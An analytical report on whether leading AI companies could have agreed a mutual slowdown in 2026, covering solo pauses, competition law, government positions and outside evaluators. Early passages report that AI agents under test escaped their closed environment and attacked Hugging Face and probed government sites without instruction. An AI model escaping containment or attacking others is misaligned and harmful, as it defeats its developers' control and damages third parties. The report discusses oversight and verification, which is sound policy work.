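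The next month, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop the tools for setting a deliberate pace. Signing did not commit anyone to slowing down. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, added that he wanted developers to start designing such tools before the government got involved.

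Also in July, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's briefing *AI Pacing Agreements*. OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training and its work on Astra, its next model. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that the training pause lasted two weeks and that it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

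Amodei cited this incident on 12 September when he called for the whole industry to slow down. His other reason, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), was the growing use of AI to build the next generation of AI, known as recursive self-improvement. He proposed that companies take enough time to make their models safe, not that they halt training. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

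His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law required it. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did.

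Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that he agreed on the need to pace frontier development and that OpenAI would admit evaluators too (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". He later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, however, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and noted that Meta had delayed a model of its own (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, September 2026).

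OpenAI stopped work again in late September. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, September 2026).

Anthropic took its largest step in November, when it paused the general release of new frontier models and postponed the start of pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks to January. It also introduced a 14-day wait before a new frontier model could help improve its successors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* quotes Amodei as saying that no safety incident had prompted the delay. He said the delay had let Anthropic move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

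| When (2026) | Developer | Commitment or action | Condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Weakened its pledge to pause | Needs a significant lead before it would pause | Semafor |
| June | Anthropic | Said it expected to slow down or pause | Other leading developers verifiably do the same | Felstead |
| August | OpenAI | Paused some training for two weeks | None involving rivals | OpenAI |
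| 12 September | Anthropic | Promised access to outside evaluators | None | Amodei |
| 12 September | OpenAI | Promised similar access | None stated | Singh |
| Mid-September | Meta | Said it had delayed its Muse model | None involving rivals | ETV Bharat |
| Late September | OpenAI | Paused training of its latest models | Resumes when confident in its safeguards | Associated Press |
| November | Anthropic | Delayed pretraining, held back releases, added a 14-day wait | Extends the training delay if not satisfied with its own progress | The Straits Times |

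Only Anthropic's statement of June offered rivals a slowdown in return for their own. The actual pauses did not depend on what rivals did.

### What the lone pauses show

These pauses are hard to reconcile with the claim that no company can slow down by itself, since OpenAI and Anthropic each did so without waiting for the other. Anthropic's November delay is the stronger evidence. OpenAI had to stop and fix a fault because its agents had just attacked somebody, but no such incident preceded Anthropic's delay.

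The delays were significant by the industry's standards. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a post hostile to the plan, reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial". He reasoned that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up half of it.

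Anthropic had already gone through a longer delay of a different sort, evidently without losing its place in the race. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back Mythos, one of its strongest models, from February to June, and had probably given up a significant part of a several-month lead. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, quotes the remark. Yet in mid-September *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described Anthropic as winning the race.

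But Anthropic delayed the release of Mythos, not its development, and it gave some partners early access. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* describes a consortium whose members used a preview of the model to look for security flaws in critical infrastructure. Tech Trenches makes a related criticism of the November delay. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November, so it still released the products it could sell that quarter. Its shares rose by about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement. The blog concedes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is poor evidence of investors' view of the delay.

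The lone pauses therefore refute the broad claim but not a narrower one. A developer can withstand a delay of some weeks, but it may be unable to withstand the year or two that Amodei thinks would make a large difference. Anthropic wrote in its June essay that a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation it thought was missing. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic's restraint did not prevent those releases, though it may have influenced its rivals in other ways.

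The pauses also limit what a developer can blame on competition. If Anthropic could choose to lose six weeks, it would struggle to argue that competition left it no time for a four-week safety test. A rival of similar strength would struggle to argue this too.

### Would an agreement break competition law?

The Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. They condemn a few kinds without considering any justification, and an agreement to limit output is a standard example. Car makers that agreed to build fewer cars could not defend the agreement by arguing that the roads were crowded.

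Felstead thinks a court might treat a joint pause the same way, because the companies would be agreeing not to develop or release products. Holland & Knight adds that a court could see a pacing agreement as a plan to slow innovation.

Even a court willing to weigh benefits against harms might not count safety as a benefit. An association of engineers once banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because Congress had already chosen competition. Felstead accepts that judges might be more lenient about AI, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had bought nothing from the companies. But a developer's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

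The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and other developers are told to stop work on similar ones. The developers investigate the danger and resume work once they have met agreed safety standards. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal contract between the companies carries the most risk. The risk is in between if each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor. The companies would then have no contract with each other, but one company's failed test would still stop another's work.

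Felstead notes that features such as firm commitments, duties to notify rivals, inspections and penalties for cheating make a pause effective but also help to prove that an illegal agreement exists. This makes it difficult for a conscientious developer to make a genuine offer, because it has to state terms and propose checks, and each of these makes the offer riskier in court.

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow development, which they say made the subscriptions less valuable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs rely heavily on the public replies to Amodei. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) notes that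 they acknowledge AI may be dangerous but still argue that the alleged agreement is unlawful.

Endorsing an essay falls short of agreeing to limit output, and the plaintiffs would have to prove that the companies made such an agreement. Still, the suit means that even a published offer carries legal risk. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs do not object to each company deciding on its own to slow down.

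Holland & Knight says that the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which gives joint research some antitrust protection, would protect a pacing agreement only partially. In December 2024, the outgoing administration withdrew the government's general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. AI Central reports that the antitrust agencies asked for comments on new guidelines in February 2026 but had not issued any by July.

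In October, the Justice Department was reportedly considering new guidance, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. A 2014 policy statement already reassures companies that share technical information about cyberattacks, such as malware signatures, but it does not clearly cover an agreement about when to train or release a model. Companies can also ask the department to review a proposed collaboration in advance, but a favourable answer would not remove all the antitrust risk because, as Felstead points out, federal enforcement decisions do not bind state attorneys general.

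Developers have asked for more. In September Amodei wanted the government to mediate between companies, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging".

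Other officials doubted that developers needed an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. Stanley Woodward, who was running the division in October, said that any leading developer with a concern "would get a meeting". These remarks weaken the claim that the law forbids all cooperation, but they do not settle whether rivals may agree to develop more slowly, the question that matters most here.

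According to the Los Angeles Times, Altman replied to Amodei that OpenAI saw no need to wait for a legal exemption or a new law before giving people confidence in the companies' safety work. He is plainly right about outside evaluators, because OpenAI can admit them without any agreement with Anthropic. But he did not say that the two companies could lawfully agree to delay their next models. His statement therefore makes it harder to cite the law as an excuse for having done nothing, though the companies could still cite it to excuse not having signed a joint limit.

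Competition law is a real obstacle to a private contract between rivals, but it does not prevent a developer from slowing down alone for a while, opening its work to inspection or asking for a law. Felstead points out that a law requiring every developer to stop at a certain level of danger would largely remove the antitrust problem, because developers who obeyed it would not be conspiring. A developer that cites competition law as an obstacle should be able to show that it took up Woodward's invitation, preferably with draft terms for him to read.

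### Would governments help?

A developer can also ask its government for binding limits, but in September 2026 the most important government, that of the United States, was unwilling to help. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, reports that President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" within three days of Amodei's essay. The commentator Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump also said "whoever wins AI wins".

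The White House was more receptive to outside checks. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026), described internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and none of these measures limits the pace of development. But it shows that Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI could all sign one document with the government taking part. A similar forum could consider a slowdown if the President changed his mind.

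In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed several measures to Congress, including a legal limit on how fast AI could help build its successors. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. He compared the rule to a control rod that keeps a nuclear reaction from running away. Such a law would bind companies that refused to cooperate, so it would address the fear that a careless rival would take the lead, at least within the United States.

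The other obstacle is China. Amodei's third step has four levels, ranging from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons to a full pause. One of the higher levels is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He compared this limit with the treaties that capped American and Soviet missiles and thought it barely achievable, according to the Argentine report *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (Infobae, 2026).

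In late September, the US and Chinese governments announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with another exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). Amodei welcomed the hotline at the end of November. It can stop an accident from becoming a crisis, but it does not commit either country to slow down. Chinese reactions to Amodei's September essay were hostile. Alberto quotes the state-run *Global Times*, which accused him of trying to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

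The New Indian Express column suggests that Amodei's plan makes agreement harder. He wants the United States to slow down while it widens its lead over China by restricting exports of advanced chips. The columnist applies a model by Roussel and colleagues in which a state that is behind may race while the leader pauses. The weaker state stops racing if it grows more afraid of a catastrophe, but a shortage of chips does not have the same effect. On this view, sharing evidence of dangerous incidents with Beijing would do more for a mutual slowdown than export controls.

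The criticism is fair but incomplete, because export controls also reduce what American developers would lose by slowing down if China did not. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei supports the controls so that a slowdown does not let China overtake. He can consistently want both an agreement and protection in case there is none, although Chinese leaders may find it hard to believe he wants an agreement while they face the controls.

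Governments' reluctance supports a developer's claim that a mutual slowdown was unavailable, because no developer can pass a law or sign a treaty. But a rich company can influence what governments do. To judge the claim, outsiders would need to know what each developer asked governments for in private, and whether its lobbyists said the same thing as its chief executive.

### What can anyone check?

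Embedded evaluators are the most developed answer. Under Amodei's plan, they would have desks, passes and company computers, and could check whether a company followed its stated training and safety practices. They could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control, though the company could remove sensitive details. It could not remove a conclusion just because it disliked it.

Anthropic agreed in October to admit METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. In November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times. Rivals would need this sort of information to agree on a pace, and a year earlier they would have had to take Anthropic's word for it.

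The arrangement has weaknesses. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators everything "employee-like access" promised, partly because they want to protect their trade secrets. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* questions the evaluators' independence, reporting that a funder of METR has personal ties to Anthropic's leadership and that Anthropic will pay another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. A rival might reasonably want evaluators that Anthropic hadn't chosen or paid.

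Outsiders without access to the company can verify much less. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the day it begins. Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in its IPO filings, which the blog accepts as evidence of some delay because lying to investors is legally dangerous. But Anthropic also decides what counts as safety work, which its 14-day rule exempts. A rival could not tell from a press release whether the company had labelled ordinary research as safety research.

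The New Indian Express column compares the problem with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. A satellite can count missiles, but it cannot tell whether a data centre is training a new model or answering users' questions.

These difficulties affect some limits more than others. An evaluator inside a company could probably confirm that a training run had not started before January, or that the company had not used a new model to develop its successor for 60 days. Confirming that self-improvement had stayed below a certain rate would be much harder, because the companies would first have to agree on how to measure it. A simple delay among American developers that admit evaluators therefore seems possible to check now, though imperfectly, but an agreement with Chinese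 developers seems possible to check only if they admit inspectors too.

### Are the calls for a slowdown self-serving?

Many critics think so. Karpf grants that a commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself, and notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for restraint. The American Conservative argues that costly rules would crush new companies and leave Anthropic with a cartel. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, makes a similar complaint in the Freedom Bunker post, and adds that Amodei, who says a great deal about controlling AI, never mentions controlling the officials who would regulate it.

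A leading company has an obvious reason to favor a freeze, so these suspicions are sensible, and they bear on what terms would be fair. For example, a slowdown that exempted small developers would protect Anthropic from new competitors less than one that made every developer pay for the same inspections.

But self-interest does not make an escape less available. If the leading companies would profit from a mutual slowdown, they have fewer excuses for not arranging one. Commercial motives also explain some of the record poorly. A company that wanted only to protect its lead would not have given up six weeks of that lead unless it expected investors or regulators to reward it for doing so.

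Other critics think a slowdown would do harm. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) recalls that in 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei was then research director, withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of fake news and spam. The model now looks primitive, and later systems have helped with medicine and mathematics. The article argues that after failed warnings people should demand evidence for new ones, and that an international regime might restrict what Americans can build and say. The plaintiffs in the September lawsuit argue that competition makes each company answerable for its own safety, while a joint agreement would let private companies set the terms for everyone.

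Amodei agrees that delay has victims. He writes that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later. If a slowdown would cause more deaths than it prevented, it would not be a safe way out, and a developer would need no excuse for refusing it. The GPT-2 example is weak evidence that it would, however. OpenAI feared then that people might misuse a text generator, whereas in 2026 its agents attacked another company without anyone telling them to. A delay of a few weeks also does far less harm than the long halt that The Blaze fears, and Amodei says that progress would still seem fast.

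### Were the attempts genuine?

Anthropic has the strongest record of seeking a mutual slowdown. It stated a condition under which it expected to slow down, opened itself to inspection before anyone else had agreed, asked for legal permission to talk to rivals, and raised the subject again after the President rejected it. Its chief executive supports a law that would bind Anthropic. He fought a 2025 attempt to stop American states from regulating AI, and thezvi quotes him as still opposing broad limits on their power to regulate it.

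Its weakest point is that rivals had few specific terms to accept. The June statement set no length, starting date or limit. In the November essay, Amodei finally specified a waiting period, but he proposed 60 to 90 days to Congress and adopted 14 days for his own company. A public promise to wait 60 days once OpenAI and Google did the same would be easier for those companies to answer, though the lawsuit shows why Anthropic's lawyers might object.

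Anthropic has also left some doubt about how much of a slowdown it wants. In June it expected to join a verified pause. In November Amodei called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might get ahead and because AI has great benefits, though he still favoured a slower pace. The two positions are compatible if he objects only to a pause that leaves China out. thezvi asks him to say plainly whether he would want a pause that included everybody. A rival deciding how to respond would also need to know this.

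OpenAI took two real steps. On the day Anthropic announced its evaluators, OpenAI promised to match them, and it accepted delays after its own agents misbehaved. The promise is a small example of conditional cooperation working, since Anthropic acted and its main competitor followed within hours. But when Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself, he proposed no limit that Anthropic could have accepted or checked. Singh notes that OpenAI had called for stronger external oversight three days earlier. That counts in OpenAI's favour, provided it did not work against the same rules in private.

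There is less evidence that Google DeepMind is willing to join a mutual slowdown. Hassabis endorsed the proposal, and senior colleagues signed the July statement. Google's later releases do not prove that he was insincere, since a developer may keep up with its rivals while they negotiate, but they do mean that the evidence of its willingness is mostly verbal. Google could provide stronger evidence by admitting evaluators on the terms that Anthropic and OpenAI accepted.

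Musk's support is hard to interpret. Delaying public releases while research continues at full speed would give people some protection from misuse. But the danger Amodei described comes largely from models building other models inside the companies, and withholding products does nothing about that. Musk may have been predicting what his competitors would do. If he was instead describing what SpaceXAI would accept, he was not offering the slowdown Amodei had asked for.

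Among the large American developers, Meta most clearly appeared unwilling to slow down. Its chief scientist signed the July statement, but Zuckerberg, who controls the company, did not think the industry needed to slow down. Delaying one model shows some care about safety, but not that Meta would have joined the others, so it could not easily excuse itself by pointing to their reluctance.

The most important missing evidence concerns private conversations between developers. If one developer sent another a detailed proposal and the other refused, that would strengthen the first company's excuse and weaken the second's. Alternatively, the chief executives may have praised each other in public and never followed up. The September lawsuit could reveal some of this, because plaintiffs can demand internal documents if a case goes far enough.

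### How open was the option?

A short slowdown was open to the leading American companies in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic each carried one out alone. If they had paused at the same time, each would have lost less ground to the other, although coordinating the dates might have raised a problem under competition law. Each could still have announced its own pause and invited outsiders to verify it.

A common waiting period for American developers was less certain but still possible. The leaders of four major companies had said they supported a slower pace, and two had promised to admit the evaluators who could check it. Officials had offered to discuss competition law. But the companies had no assurance that a court would allow a joint limit, Meta seemed unwilling, and the President opposed a slowdown. Such a rule probably had a fair chance only if the companies drafted one and took it to the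 Justice Department or Congress together. They took a first step by approaching Congress in October.

A slowdown of a year or more, which would do the most for safety, was not open to developers by the end of November. It would probably have to include China, and the American and Chinese governments had agreed to talk about incidents but not to limit their companies. No inspectors had the kind of access to Chinese developers that METR had at Anthropic. No American company could have arranged such limits or access by itself.

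A mutual slowdown also became more open to developers over time. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all developers to stop their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but Felstead notes that no developer paused, since none could be confident that others would follow. Amodei thinks a pause would have achieved little then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers to come. By late 2026 developers had better reasons to slow down and some means of checking each other. Their main rivals had also publicly supported a slowdown, so a company could no longer use its rivals' silence as an excuse, as it could have in 2023.
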